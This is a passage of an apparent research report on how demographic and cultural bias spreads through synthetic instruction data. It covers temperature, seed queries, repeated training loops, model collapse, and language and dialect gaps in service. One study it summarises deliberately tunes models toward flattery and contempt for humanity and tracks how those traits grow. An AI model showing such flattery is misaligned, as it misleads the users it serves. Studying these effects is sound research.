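A generator chooses each word, or piece of a word, at random according to the model's probabilities. Developers can adjust these probabilities with a setting called temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a lower temperature makes the likely options even more likely. The formula in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, then divides each result by their total so that they add up to 1.

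Suppose a generator writing about a nurse makes the nurse a woman with probability 80% and a man with probability 20%. If a temperature of 0.7 applied directly to that choice, the probability of a man would be:

0.2^(1/0.7) / (0.8^(1/0.7) + 0.2^(1/0.7)) = 0.100 / (0.727 + 0.100) = 12.1%

Men would lose about two fifths of their share. Smaller groups would lose a larger fraction, so a group with a 2% share would fall to about 0.4%. Two groups with equal shares would stay equal. The formula multiplies the logit of each share by 1/T, so if the generator's original probabilities matched the seeds exactly, the propagation slope would be 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

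Real sampling may not follow this pattern, because temperature acts on the next word, not on the choice of group. Suppose the nurse is a woman 80% of the time and a man 20% of the time, the nurse's sex shows only in the first name, and each name is a single choice. If all the men are named David and the women are spread evenly over 16 names, David is the most likely name, and a temperature of 0.7 raises the share of men from 20% to 31.2%. If all the women are named Maria and the men are spread evenly over 20 names, the same temperature lowers the share of men to 3.7%.

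Ordinary temperature considers only the next word, which Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023) call "myopic" in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*. To sharpen the probabilities of whole texts, a sampler would have to take every possible continuation into account, as *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) explains. For example, two opening words can be equally likely when one leads to a single very common request and the other to hundreds of rare ones. Sharpening whole requests would favour the word that leads to the common request, while word-by-word temperature treats the two words alike at that point.

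For reasons like these, Mattei and Loureiro dispute the common claim that a higher temperature makes a language model's output more diverse. A higher temperature may also do little to improve the quality of the data. When Yu and colleagues raised the temperature for their simple news prompts, the resulting classifiers didn't improve significantly.

Temperature can also affect copying. Proskurina and colleagues had their small model continue human-written biographies from the first few words. At temperatures of 0.3 and 0.6, the model's continuations stayed closer in meaning to those words than the human continuations did. At 1.2, they strayed further than the human ones when the opening was long. A low temperature could therefore strengthen both the generator's habits and the influence of the seeds.

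### Does the generator matter more than the seeds?

If simulators behave unlike real people even when they have real people's goals, one could argue that the generator matters more than the seeds and that auditing query logs is mostly wasted effort. The similarity between models from different companies supports this view, as does Qwen-70B's 51-point gap from real examples.

But in the same experiment, the examples mattered about as much as the generator. With real examples, changing the generator changed the gap by up to 38 points. With the generator fixed, replacing 60% of the real examples with crafted records changed it by 20 to 34 points. Without Qwen-70B, the generators differed by only 6 points, so the relative importance of generator and examples depends heavily on which models one compares. Replacing 60% of the examples is also a much bigger change than most developers would make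 to their seeds.

How much the generator copies from the seeds probably also depends on the trait. Seeds strongly influence what a request is about, at least when the generator sees them or their metadata, while length and tone seem to come largely from the generator.

A developer can find out what the generator in a given pipeline copies and what it adds by running each of two generators on each of two seed sets, with the same prompts, filters and temperature. Here are invented results for the share of requests that come from one group. Generator A's row is the earlier worked example, and generator B's row is new.

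| | Seeds from the log (2% from the group) | Balanced seeds (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 1% | 6% |
| Generator B | 3% | 8% |

Balancing the seeds multiplies the group's odds in the output by 6.3 with generator A and by 2.8 with generator B. Switching from A to B multiplies the odds by 3.1 with the log's seeds but only by 1.4 with balanced seeds. Here the seeds matter more than the generator, and a developer who had already balanced them would gain little from switching to B. Running each generator without seeds would show what it writes by default.

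A test of whether the seeds or the generator matters more has to use a realistic replacement for each, because a large enough change to either will make that one look more important. The useful comparisons are between the current seeds and the best ones the developer could collect, and between the current generator and one the developer could afford to run.

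## What models learn from skewed synthetic data

Skewed synthetic instructions do harm mainly through the models trained on them, and those models may not reproduce the skew exactly. Pretraining uses far more text than any tuning set contains, so a few thousand skewed examples may change little. But tuning also affects which styles and assumptions from the pretraining text appear in the model's answers, so a small set can have effects well beyond its own subject. Experiments have found both small effects and effects that spread this way.

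### One round of training

In a study of bias inheritance published in final form in July 2026, Li and colleagues tuned language models on mixtures of human-written examples and text the models had generated themselves. They tuned each model on five mixtures, with synthetic shares of 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. Their main model was the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

The gender experiments used 3,600 examples, divided equally among architects, dentists, nurses, painters, professors and software engineers. Each example contained a short biography and asked for the person's profession. Half of the human-written biographies were about women. The table gives shortened versions of the six kinds of prompt used to generate the synthetic biographies.

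| How the prompt identifies people | One person | Two people, with a request to write about "the outstanding one" |
|---|---|---|
| By one trait | A female professor | A man and a woman who are professors at the same university |
| By several traits | A 40-year-old man influenced by Portuguese culture | Two such people who work in the same place |
| By name only | A person called João | Two named people who work in the same place |

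Li and colleagues call all six types of prompt biased, but the prompts specify only whom to write about, so any stereotypes in the biographies came from the model. A seventh, neutral prompt requested a biography of, say, a professor, without indicating the person's sex.

The researchers then tested the tuned model on 1,800 human-written biographies. Every type and amount of synthetic text made it better at recognising men's professions and worse at recognising women's. Prompts that compared two people did more damage than prompts about one person. The tuned model also recommended higher salaries than before for both sexes, but the increase was larger for men with every type of prompt except the comparison of two named people.

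In another test, the model had to choose by name among eight equally qualified candidates. They were a man and a woman from each of four cultures. Tuning made the model choose Spanish names more often and Arabic names less often. The neutral prompts led to the largest disparities, so a developer who checked the prompts for mentions of gender or culture would have approved the set that led to the most bias in this test.

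The neutral biographies also show why counting how often each group appears isn't enough. Llama wrote more about women than about men in five of the six professions, including software engineering, yet accuracy on women's biographies fell after tuning. Li and colleagues suspect that men dominate the pretraining data and that tuning strengthened this imbalance. Another possibility is that the women Llama invented resembled one another more than real women do, so the extra biographies taught the model little.

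### Results that point the other way

The cultural experiments used 2,833 examples based on international opinion surveys. For some of the synthetic examples, the model answered survey questions in an assigned role, such as "a person influenced by Arabic culture". Li and colleagues then tested the tuned models on 16,980 items from 16 sets of Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish text.

Accuracy fell on tasks that the researchers considered directly related to bias, such as detecting misogyny or insults, and it fell further as the share of synthetic data grew. But on loosely related tasks, such as detecting hate speech or spam, a synthetic share of 10% or 20% generally improved accuracy for all four cultures, possibly because it gave the model more training data for each culture. The two groups of tasks are also not cleanly separated, since one dataset in the loosely related group consists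 of tweets collected to study misogyny.

The effect on stories differed by culture. The model used more negative adjectives in stories about characters with Arabic names when the synthetic share was 20% or 50%. It used fewer in stories about characters with Spanish names at every share.

Other models sometimes moved in the opposite direction from Llama. After the researchers tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on 89,600 biographies, half of them synthetic, it recommended lower salaries for men and higher ones for women, and chose women for jobs more often. Four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, behaved like Llama, and the larger ones generally produced wider salary gaps. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model behaved like GPT-4o-mini.

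One explanation is that companies train some models to avoid disadvantaging women, and that tuning a model on its own text strengthens whatever tendency it already has. If so, the direction of the bias depends on which model writes the data. But each model in these experiments was trained on its own text, so the results can't show whether the direction depends on the model that writes the data or the model that learns from it. Many developers instead train on data written by another company's model, as NVIDIA did with GPT-OSS-120B.

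### How closely this resembles bias from user queries

A skewed query log, unlike a prompt that asks for a biography of a woman, mostly leaves people out, and the generator fills the gap. The neutral prompt is the closest match because it let the generator decide whom to write about. But it contained no real queries, so it can't show bias inherited from them.

The biography experiment resembles a skewed log in that the content of the requests changed how the tuned model treated men and women. The synthetic text was in the requests, and each response was just the name of a profession. In the survey experiment, the model also supplied the answers, which is closer to a pipeline that keeps real prompts and has a generator write new responses.

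A weakness of the experiments is that the baseline contained no synthetic text. They compare human text with a mixture of human and synthetic text, rather than biased synthetic text with balanced synthetic text, so some of the harm could come from machine-written text in general. That could explain the lower scores for detecting misogyny, but it does not explain well why accuracy on the biographies rose for men and fell for women.

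The size of the effects is also hard to generalize. Li and colleagues tuned their model on thousands of copies of one kind of question, whereas few requests in a general instruction set would concern anyone's profession, which would dilute the effect. But the effect could also be stronger, because the synthetic share was at most 50% in these experiments, while in some of the open recipes described earlier a model wrote nearly every response. The study is good evidence that generated text can change how a model treats groups, but weak evidence of how much a skewed query log would affect that treatment, or in which direction.

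### Why repeated rounds need not make bias worse

Developers often build new datasets from older synthetic ones, as *WizardLM* did with Alpaca's instructions. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models*, each round of such a loop compounds the one before. Whether this happens depends on the propagation slope. Suppose the output of each round supplies the seeds for the next, and the generator stays the same. If r is a group's share in one round and r′ its share in the next, then

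logit r′ = a + b × logit r

where b is the propagation slope and a is a constant push from the generator. If b is between 0 and 1, differences between the starting shares shrink every round, and the group's share settles at a level that depends only on the generator. If b is 1 and a is negative, the share falls steadily. If b is above 1, a small share can shrink faster and faster.

For example, the two invented generators from the earlier comparison, A and B, have slopes of about 1.09 and 0.61.

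| Generator and seeds | Seeds | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, seeds from the log | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| A, balanced seeds | 10% | 6% | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| B, seeds from the log | 2% | 3% | 3.8% | 4.4% |
| B, balanced seeds | 10% | 8% | 7.0% | 6.4% |

With generator B, both rows approach 5.6%. The seeds matter less each round, and eventually the bias comes entirely from the generator. With generator A, balanced seeds only delay the loss. These calculations assume that the slope is the same at every share, which may not be true of real generators.

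A small experiment with gender stereotypes looks more like generator B. In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) gave a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model 50 seed instructions, such as a request to describe a nurse's responsibilities. The model wrote five new instructions from each seed, then five from each of those, and the third generation had 6,250. The researchers did not retrain the model between generations.

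They started with three sets of seeds and measured bias in two ways. One measure uses another model to estimate similarity in meaning, and counts instructions that are much closer to typically male examples than to typically female ones, or the reverse. The other counts stereotyped pairings of pronouns and occupations among the instructions that mention gender.

| Seeds | By meaning: start | By meaning: third generation | By pronouns: start | By pronouns: third generation |
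|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low bias | 8.0% | 10.9% | 20.0% | 34.2% |
| Medium bias | 18.0% | 13.4% | 46.7% | 57.9% |
| High bias | 27.3% | 20.3% | 54.2% | 53.5% |

Kattamuri and colleagues conclude that the bias moves toward a level natural to the model, which they put at 11% to 13% by the first measure. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data, because the most biased set was still at 20.3% after three generations and, when measured by pronouns, the medium set moved away from the low set's level. The two measures also disagree about whether the medium set became more or less biased.

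The two measures agree more closely on the influence of the seeds. Comparing the low and high sets gives a slope across all three generations of about 0.50 by meaning and 0.51 by pronouns, so about half of the initial difference on the logit scale had disappeared. This result comes from one small model and one kind of bias, but it contradicts the claim about compounding.

### How fresh human data limit the drift

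When developers also retrain the model every round, its errors can enter the next training set. Taori and Hashimoto worked out how large this effect can get. In their setting, people keep adding their own examples while the current model labels or completes others, and developers then retrain on everything collected so far.

Suppose a model's output is never more than δ more biased than its training data. Each round adds m human examples and k from the model. Let x be the excess bias in the accumulated data once it has stopped changing. The new examples must then have the same average excess as the old ones:

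x = k(x + δ) / (m + k)

Solving this gives x = kδ/m. The model adds another δ, so its total excess is δ(m + k)/m. If δ is 2 percentage points and a fifth of the new examples are human, the limit is 10 points. If half are human, it is 4 points. Without any human examples, there is no limit. This shortcut finds only the long-run value, but Taori and Hashimoto prove that the same bound holds in every round.

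The bound is most useful when δ is small, meaning that the model is consistently calibrated (Taori and Hashimoto call this "uniform faithfulness" in the published version of their paper). They first tested the bound on pictures, half of which showed dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model labelled 80% of the new pictures, its share of dog labels had risen by only 0.8 percentage points.

The result was much worse for pictures of people doing stereotypically female activities, such as cooking. Women made up about 70% of the people in the original labels, but the first model labelled 90% as female. With this 20-point excess, even if half of the new labels come from people, the bound is 40 points above the original 70%. That is 110%, so the bound does not limit the share labelled female. After 16 rounds, that share had reached 95%. For activities where the original labels were mostly male, the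 model's labels became more male.

In the text experiment, the way the model chose its words made a large difference. GPT-2 supplied four-fifths of the new completions for sentences from the web, and people supplied the rest. With a method close to ordinary sampling, the average number of quotation marks per completion, a simple sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 in 13 rounds. With beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7 and exceeded the predicted limit. Low temperatures also favour probable words, so they too could make a loop less stable.

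The proof assumes that the inputs keep coming from the same human source and that only the model's outputs feed back. This is true of a pipeline that keeps drawing real prompts from a stable log and has a model answer them, but not of Self-Instruct and its successors, in which the model also writes the requests, so the mix of subjects and users can drift as well.

A stable training loop can still be unfair, because fresh human data pull the model back toward the people who supplied them. If those people are WildChat's users, the loop's data can include too few questions about cooking.

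### How a group can disappear

Even a generator that preserves the proportions of its input can miss a rare topic by chance. If each round of generation copies only the previous round's output, later rounds then have no examples of that topic to copy. Suppose one request in 10,000 is about a particular illness, and each round generates 10,000 requests at random in the previous round's proportions. The illness has a 37% chance of disappearing after one round and about a 73% chance of having disappeared after five. With 300,000 requests per round, the expected number about the illness would start at 30, and an early disappearance would be very unlikely.

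Models trained on the output of earlier models lose rare cases and accumulate errors, until their output may bear little resemblance to the original data. Researchers call this wider problem model collapse. *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) tested how it affects social groups, using chains of image generators and classifiers in which each generator learned from the previous one's pictures and each classifier learned from the previous one's labels.

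In a chain that started from photographs of celebrities, the gender that the researchers treated as the minority eventually fell to 0% of the generated faces. The classifiers, which predicted whether a face had been rated attractive, lost about 15% in accuracy. A set of faces labelled by age and race deteriorated badly but kept its balance between groups. Coloured handwritten digits merged into a shape like an 8, also with little change in the balance between the colours that stood for groups. Collapse therefore doesn't always erase a group, and Wyllie and colleagues found it hard to predict which category would take over.

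Training on half real and half synthetic data greatly slowed the collapse. But the researchers also simulated people who leave a service because it works badly for them. When they leave, the remaining real data becomes less representative, so fresh human data may no longer provide the fixed standard that Taori and Hashimoto's proof depends on.

In the experiments with chains of classifiers, accuracy was close to 100% and fairness looked nearly perfect when the researchers scored each classifier against labels from the one before it. The decline was visible only when they scored the classifiers against the original data. A developer could miss a similar decline by testing a new assistant on requests from the model that generated its training data and using that model's answers as the standard.

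These were small image models, and the celebrity chain had at most ten generations trained only on synthetic data. Instruction pipelines usually keep some human data and filter the rest, so complete erasure within a few rounds is less likely. It is easier to imagine them losing a rare subject or a small language.

### Fairness collapse in a small language model

Proskurina and colleagues repeatedly trained a model on text it had generated and reported that unfairness grows before a model's general abilities decline. They call this fairness collapse. Their model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, has half a billion parameters, far fewer than any leading assistant. They first trained it on their balanced set of 27,752 human-written biographies. They then had it generate a new set, trained it on that set, and repeated the cycle five times.

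It wrote the new biographies in two ways. In seeded generation, it continued real biographies from their first 30 tokens (words or parts of words), so on average only about half of each synthetic biography was machine-written. In few-shot generation, it was given three real examples and wrote whole biographies.

The main measure of unfairness is the equal-opportunity gap. The researchers asked the model to choose between a person's real profession and a related one, such as nurse and physician. For each of the 28 professions, they subtracted the accuracy for women from the accuracy for men, then combined the differences into one figure that gives extra weight to large ones. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects where random guessing scores about 25%.

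In a control, the model trained repeatedly on the original human biographies. All three versions share the first training on human text, and the table counts rounds from the end of that training. The control has four more rounds after it.

| Round | Seeded: gap | Seeded: MMLU | Few-shot: gap | Few-shot: MMLU | Human text only: gap | Human text only: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
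| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 40.6 | 12.6 | 40.3 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5 | 18.8 | 38.8 | 11.3 | 38.2 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5 | 15.6 | 29.2 | 12.4 | 36.3 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8 | 13.9 | 26.9 | 12.6 | 34.6 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1 | 13.5 | 24.6 | – | – |

The gap rose from 13.2 to 19.4 with seeded generation but stayed between 11.3 and 13.2 in the control. This is good evidence that the synthetic text, and not just further training, widened the gap.

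MMLU scores, by contrast, fell almost as fast in the control as in the seeded run, where they dropped ten points over five rounds. After four rounds, the score was 33.8 in the seeded run and 34.6 in the control. Most of the decline therefore came from training a small model only on biographies, and is not evidence of model collapse.

Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, fell from 16.1 to 10.6 with seeded generation. The researchers measured it on the text the model was training on in each round, so the drop shows that the model fitted its latest training text more closely, but gives little evidence of how well it would predict anything else.

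The results partly support the claim about timing. In the first seeded round, the gap rose by 2.7 points while the MMLU score barely changed. But the gap increased most in the fourth round, when MMLU had already fallen by more than six points. With few-shot generation, both the gap and MMLU got worse from the start.

The best evidence that unfairness appears before general decline comes from another version of the experiment, in which the researchers restarted training from the same model every round and carried over only the synthetic text. After one seeded round, the gap was 17.5 and MMLU was still 42.2. Over the next four rounds, the gap moved between 14.2 and 18.3 with no steady trend, so most of the unfairness appeared in the first round and did not build up. The published tables have no error bars, and the control's gap varied by almost two points on unchanged data, so small movements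 between rounds may be noise.

The few-shot results show that the gap can be misleading on its own. It peaked at 18.8 in round two and then returned almost to where it started, while MMLU accuracy fell to chance and accuracy on professions fell from 80% to 72%. The gap may have narrowed because the model got worse for both men and women, since a model that guessed every answer would treat them alike.

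Three professions, attorneys, nurses and pastors, account for 57% of the squared differences used to calculate the final overall figure. The gap for pastors was already large at the start. By the last seeded round, the model correctly classified biographies of male attorneys 49 percentage points more often than those of female attorneys, which it more often labelled as paralegals'. It correctly classified biographies of female nurses 43 points more often than those of male nurses, which it tended to label as physicians'.

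Another stereotype test showed no clear trend. It measures how often the model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence about gender than to a matched alternative. The share was 57.8% at the start, 61.3% after one seeded round and 55.6% after five.

### When traits persist, fade or grow

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models and found less amplification. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further.) The researchers gave models one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism, flattery or contempt for humanity, by tuning them on a small set of examples. Each model then answered questions about everyday dilemmas, and its answers became the training data for the next model. A trait counted as amplified if its score rose by at least 15 points out of 100 in the fourth cycle or later.

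When ordinary tuning restarted from the original model each cycle, traits mostly stayed level or faded. Amplification was rare and sensitive to small changes. Superstitious optimism grew in one setup with 24 initial examples, but with 26 it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. When the models wrote free-form documents instead of answers, only 12 of 270 trials showed amplification. Where a trait grew, the text usually degraded too, and the most superstitious model ended up answering mostly in lucky emojis.

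Preference training, in which a model learns to make a preferred answer more probable than a rejected one, gave a different result. Roe and colleagues always treated the latest model's answers as preferred and the original model's as rejected, and they continued training the same model from cycle to cycle. Traits then grew reliably, sometimes to an extreme. When they restarted from the original model every cycle, the growth mostly disappeared.

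This fits Proskurina and colleagues' finding that the seeded gap was largest when the same model kept training on its own text. In Li and colleagues' repeated experiments, each round mixed 3,600 human biographies with synthetic ones from the neutral prompt, at a synthetic share of 50%. The salary gap also widened there, as recommendations rose for men and fell for women, and accuracy on professions eventually declined for both sexes. Fresh human text didn't prevent these changes. The wider gap doesn't necessarily contradict Taori and Hashimoto, because their limit allows some growth and their proof doesn't cover a model that writes both the biographies and the answers.

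Demographic bias may also behave differently from the traits that Roe and colleagues studied. A judge can score flattery in a single answer, but no single answer shows that a dataset leaves out questions from older people. The researchers also used a fixed set of questions, so their experiments did not test how the mix of requests would drift.

### From query log to assistant

None of these experiments traces the effect of a skewed query log through to a deployed assistant. Researchers would have to vary the mix of real queries, generate instructions from each version, train a model on each set, and compare how well the finished assistants serve different groups. The existing studies cover parts of this process, using different models, biases and measures. Kattamuri and colleagues changed the seeds but didn't train an assistant on the results, while Li and colleagues trained models without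 using any user queries.

It isn't safe to multiply the separate results together either. A slope of 0.5 for gender stereotypes in seed instructions can't be combined with a change in salary recommendations to predict what happens when a log contains too few questions in Portuguese. Deployed assistants also go through preference training and reinforcement learning after instruction tuning, which could correct or widen a gap left by the synthetic instructions. Some of these later stages reuse prompts from the same logs.

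## Whether propagation reinforces social inequity

The argument that propagation reinforces social inequity has five premises:

1. Some groups are under-represented in query logs.
2. Synthetic data keep this imbalance or make it worse.
3. Models trained on the data give those groups worse answers.
4. Worse answers cost people opportunities or drive them away.
5. Their absence then skews the next logs.

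The first four are enough for an inequity, such as when people lose time or money through bad answers but keep using the chatbot. The inequity reinforces itself only if people leave, or at least stop writing in their own language or dialect.

Query logs clearly under-represent many groups relative to everyone who could use a chatbot, but it is less clear that they do so relative to current users. The evidence on synthetic data is more mixed, because some pipelines carry over the skew in their seed queries while others shrink it or replace it with the generator's own.

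### Adding a language to the training data

The best evidence that the mix of instruction data affects how well models serve users comes from languages, because researchers can add a language and test what changes. In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) tuned five models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 22 mixtures of up to ten languages. They tested school arithmetic separately from API calling, in which a model picks the right software command for a user's request. Every language had the same examples in translation, so adding a language added no new content.

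The table shows the median change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the researchers added one language to English-only data.

| Language of the test | API calling | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| The added language | +9.3 | +8.4 |
| Another language, not in the data | +3.4 | +1.6 |
| English | +0.9 | +3.4 |

As the researchers added more languages to the data, performance generally kept improving in languages with little text online, such as Bengali and Swahili, but levelled off in Spanish, Japanese and English. Performance in Spanish and Japanese was also good when the data left them out but contained six or nine other languages, while performance in Bengali and Swahili depended more on including them.

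This supports the third premise, with some reservations. Each added language also increased the total number of examples, so extra training could account for some of the gain. English kept all its examples, whereas a developer limited to a fixed number of examples would have to remove some English ones to add another language. The examples were also translated from English, so the experiment tested whether a model could do arithmetic in Swahili rather than whether it could answer the questions Swahili speakers ask.

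Chitale, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *UPDESH*, also varied the content, producing 9.5 million examples in 13 Indian languages and English. For the Indian languages, one part consists of reasoning exercises translated from English, and a model wrote the other part from Wikipedia pages in each language. They tuned Microsoft's Phi-4 on each part separately and on both together. On translation and summarising tests, scored out of 100, the untuned model got 28.6. It got 1.8 after tuning on the translated exercises alone, 32.0 after tuning on the Wikipedia-based part alone, and 32.7 after tuning on both.

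Chitale and colleagues conclude that culturally grounded data are essential. But the Wikipedia-based part included translation and summarisation tasks, which may have helped more than the Indian content. A comparison on practical questions from Indian communities, judged by GPT-4o, was less clear. The model tuned on the Wikipedia-based part won 52% of its comparisons and the one tuned on translated exercises won 46%, yet the second had the higher Elo rating, which accounts for the strength of opponents.

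Predicting from a dataset how well it will serve a culture is also hard. Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness*, tuned three models on each of 9 to 13 datasets in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. They measured each dataset's vocabulary, repetition and similarity of meaning, and compared these measures with the models' scores on tests of cultural knowledge, values and norms. Some correlations were strong, but no measure predicted the scores across models, tests and languages.

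### Health questions in African American Language

Dialect can affect how well a chatbot serves people even when they all write in English. Many chatbots use a separate program, called a retriever, to search a collection of documents before they answer. If the retriever misses the right document, the chatbot may answer without it.

Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, tested six retrievers on questions that patients had sent to an online medical service. Each retriever ranked 112,165 replies from doctors, and the researchers recorded the rank of the reply that the patient had received. They compared questions in African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, with questions in what they call White Mainstream English.

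First, they took 4,999 mainstream questions and used software to rewrite each one three times with features of African American Language. Second, they used a classifier to find 647 real questions with such features and compared them with a similar number of real mainstream questions. Each question's score is 1 divided by the rank of the right reply, so first place scores 1 and second place scores 0.5. The table shows how much lower the average score was for questions in African American Language.

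| Retriever | Rewritten questions | Real questions |
|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.050 | 0.034 |
| Qwen3 | 0.023 | 0.077 |
| Llama-Nemotron | 0.051 | 0.091 |
| Octen | 0.027 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI | 0.040 | 0.064 |
| BM25 (matches words) | 0.024 | 0.040 |

A gap of 0.05 would arise if the right reply dropped from first to second place for one question in ten. All the gaps were statistically significant except BGE-large's on real questions. On the rewritten questions, the gap hardly shrank when the researchers controlled for how typical each question's words were of either dialect, so unusual vocabulary doesn't seem to explain it.

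Tang and colleagues warn that the rewritten questions probably exaggerate the effect of dialect, because the software adds errors. One question begins "Hi docta, how might can that renal functions be monitored", which reads more like a software error than real speech. The real questions avoid this problem, but their subjects differ between dialect groups. Words such as "periods" and "baby" were more typical of the African American Language set, and some subjects may be harder to search for. Translating the questions into mainstream English didn't close the gap, which also suggests that dialect is only part of the explanation. Together, the two tests are good evidence that dialect lowers the quality of retrieval, but they don't show by how much.

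Retrievers also responded to signs of a user's politics. The researchers had a model write 3,723 pairs of questions about the same news stories, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. All six retrievers favoured articles that shared the question's leaning. The effect was small. It was equivalent to replacing one left-leaning article in the top ten results with a right-leaning one for between a ninth and a quarter of the pairs.

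The study shows that the way people write can affect the answers they get. It doesn't show that skewed training data caused the gaps, because the researchers didn't retrain the retrievers on different mixtures of data.

### Do bad answers drive people away?

People use AI less where models handle the main language badly, but most of the difference has other causes. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) found that 9.9% of working-age people used AI in countries whose main language has little text online, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. After adjustment for income, electricity, internet access and age, the estimated gap was 2.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.8). The adjusted gap is about a fifth of current use in those countries, but less than a fifth of the raw gap. Two of the three alternative methods gave intervals that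 just included zero.

Their classification of countries is crude. It counts the Democratic Republic of the Congo as high-resource, presumably because French is its official language, although most people there grow up speaking another language. Errors like this could hide part of the real gap.

People can also keep using a chatbot but switch to English. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) examined 686,722 conversations from 2024 between Microsoft's Bing Copilot and 54,841 people in 227 countries and territories. In Africa and Asia, the share of users who wrote mainly in English was larger than the estimated share of the population who know it. African languages were almost absent. Languages other than English were rarely used unless models averaged about 65% or more in them on a multilingual exam, and models averaged 41% in the African languages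 tested.

This fits the argument's last premise even if no users leave. If a student in Tanzania writes in English because the Swahili answers are poor, the log still includes her, but only in English. Schoolwork may also explain the use of English, since it was the most common use in two thirds of the countries, especially poorer ones, and many African students are taught in English. Daepp and Slaughter do not claim that poor performance caused the switch. They also excluded anyone with fewer than five conversations, so their sample omits people who tried the chatbot, got useless answers and gave up.

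For *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) paid 1,000 people to copy tweets with the help of software that suggested the next word. Some copied tweets in African American English and others in standard English, and the share of each dialect in the software's training data varied. Participants then rated the software and said whether they would keep using it.

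The researchers used the answers to simulate what would happen if developers kept retraining the software on its remaining users. With ordinary training, which minimises the average error, about 70% of those copying African American tweets would stay. A method that gives more weight to the examples with the largest errors raised this to 85%. The simulation relied on the stated intentions of people who copied an assigned dialect, not necessarily their own, and the software was far simpler than a chatbot.

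In their model, a fraction v of a group's users stays each round and b new people join, so the group settles at b/(1 − v) users. If 70% stay, that is 3.3 times the number who join each round. If 85% stay, it is 6.7 times, so the better method would eventually double the group.

| Group | New users a month | Share who stay | Long-run users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well served | 1,000 | 90% | 10,000 |
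| Badly served | 1,000 | 70% | 3,333 |
| Badly served, with three times as many joining | 3,000 | 70% | 10,000 |

In the first two rows, the badly served group makes up half of the newcomers but only a quarter of the users. A model that learns mainly from the other three quarters may then serve the group even worse, which lowers v again. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that even two equal groups can become unequal in this way if people react strongly enough to errors and if improving the model for one group makes it sufficiently worse for the other.

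The second condition looks weak for languages. In Dhaliwal and colleagues' experiments, adding languages usually improved performance in English or left it unchanged, and only the smallest model got clearly worse as more were added. A large model can probably learn Swahili without getting worse at English. The loop is more plausible where a group leaves too few examples to learn from than where two groups compete for the model's capacity.

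Treating groups equally at each step doesn't necessarily stop such a loop. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) shows mathematically that common fairness rules can make a group's under-representation worse over time, depending on how people respond to the system's decisions.

The loop also depends on fresh logs. Open developers keep reusing WildChat, so people who start or stop using a chatbot today won't change those developers' seed queries. The fifth premise therefore applies mainly to companies that train on their own users' conversations. No study has followed a company's logs through several models to see whether badly served groups disappear from them.

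### Fast growth in poorer countries

OpenAI finds that ChatGPT use is growing fastest, in relative terms, in countries that rank lower on the Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. This doesn't fit a simple story in which bad answers drive poorer people away. Digital Watch's *OpenAI study shows ChatGPT adoption widening* reports that adoption rose more than four times as fast in low- and middle-income countries as in wealthier ones. ChatGPT is also gaining users in smaller languages. According to Search Engine Journal, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the largest increases in active users in June 2026 among the languages OpenAI compared.

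However, relative growth is easier from a low base. A country that goes from 1% to 5% has grown fivefold but gained only four points, while one that goes from 20% to 30% has gained ten. According to Microsoft's figures for all AI products, reported in IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), use in the second quarter of 2026 was 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South. The gap had widened from 12.1 to 12.6 points since the previous quarter, although use had grown slightly faster in the South in relative terms (5.2% against 4.7%).

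More use doesn't show that people get equally good answers either. Enough newcomers can make up for the people who leave, as the last row of the invented table shows. A free chatbot that answers badly in Burmese may still be better than anything else available. OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* reports that leading countries use three times as much of ChatGPT's reasoning per person as lagging ones, measured by the text the model produces while working on an answer. The gap could reflect harder questions or paid subscriptions rather than worse service, but it means counting users can hide large differences in what they get.

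Microsoft attributes part of the recent rise in use in Asia to models' better command of Asian languages, which supports the link between quality and use. If Microsoft is right, poor answers had been keeping people away until the models improved. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Microsoft sells these products and other things changed at the same time.

### Lost opportunities and stereotypes

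Worse answers can do harm even if nobody leaves. Allocative harm is the unfair distribution of things people need, such as jobs, loans or medical care. Representational harm comes from stereotyping or demeaning a group, and it can occur even when no decision depends on the output.

Skewed instructions can plausibly cause representational harm directly. If nearly all the nurses in the training requests are women, a model can learn to assume that nurses are women and repeat this to millions of people. This harm requires association bias, though, not just too few requests from a group.

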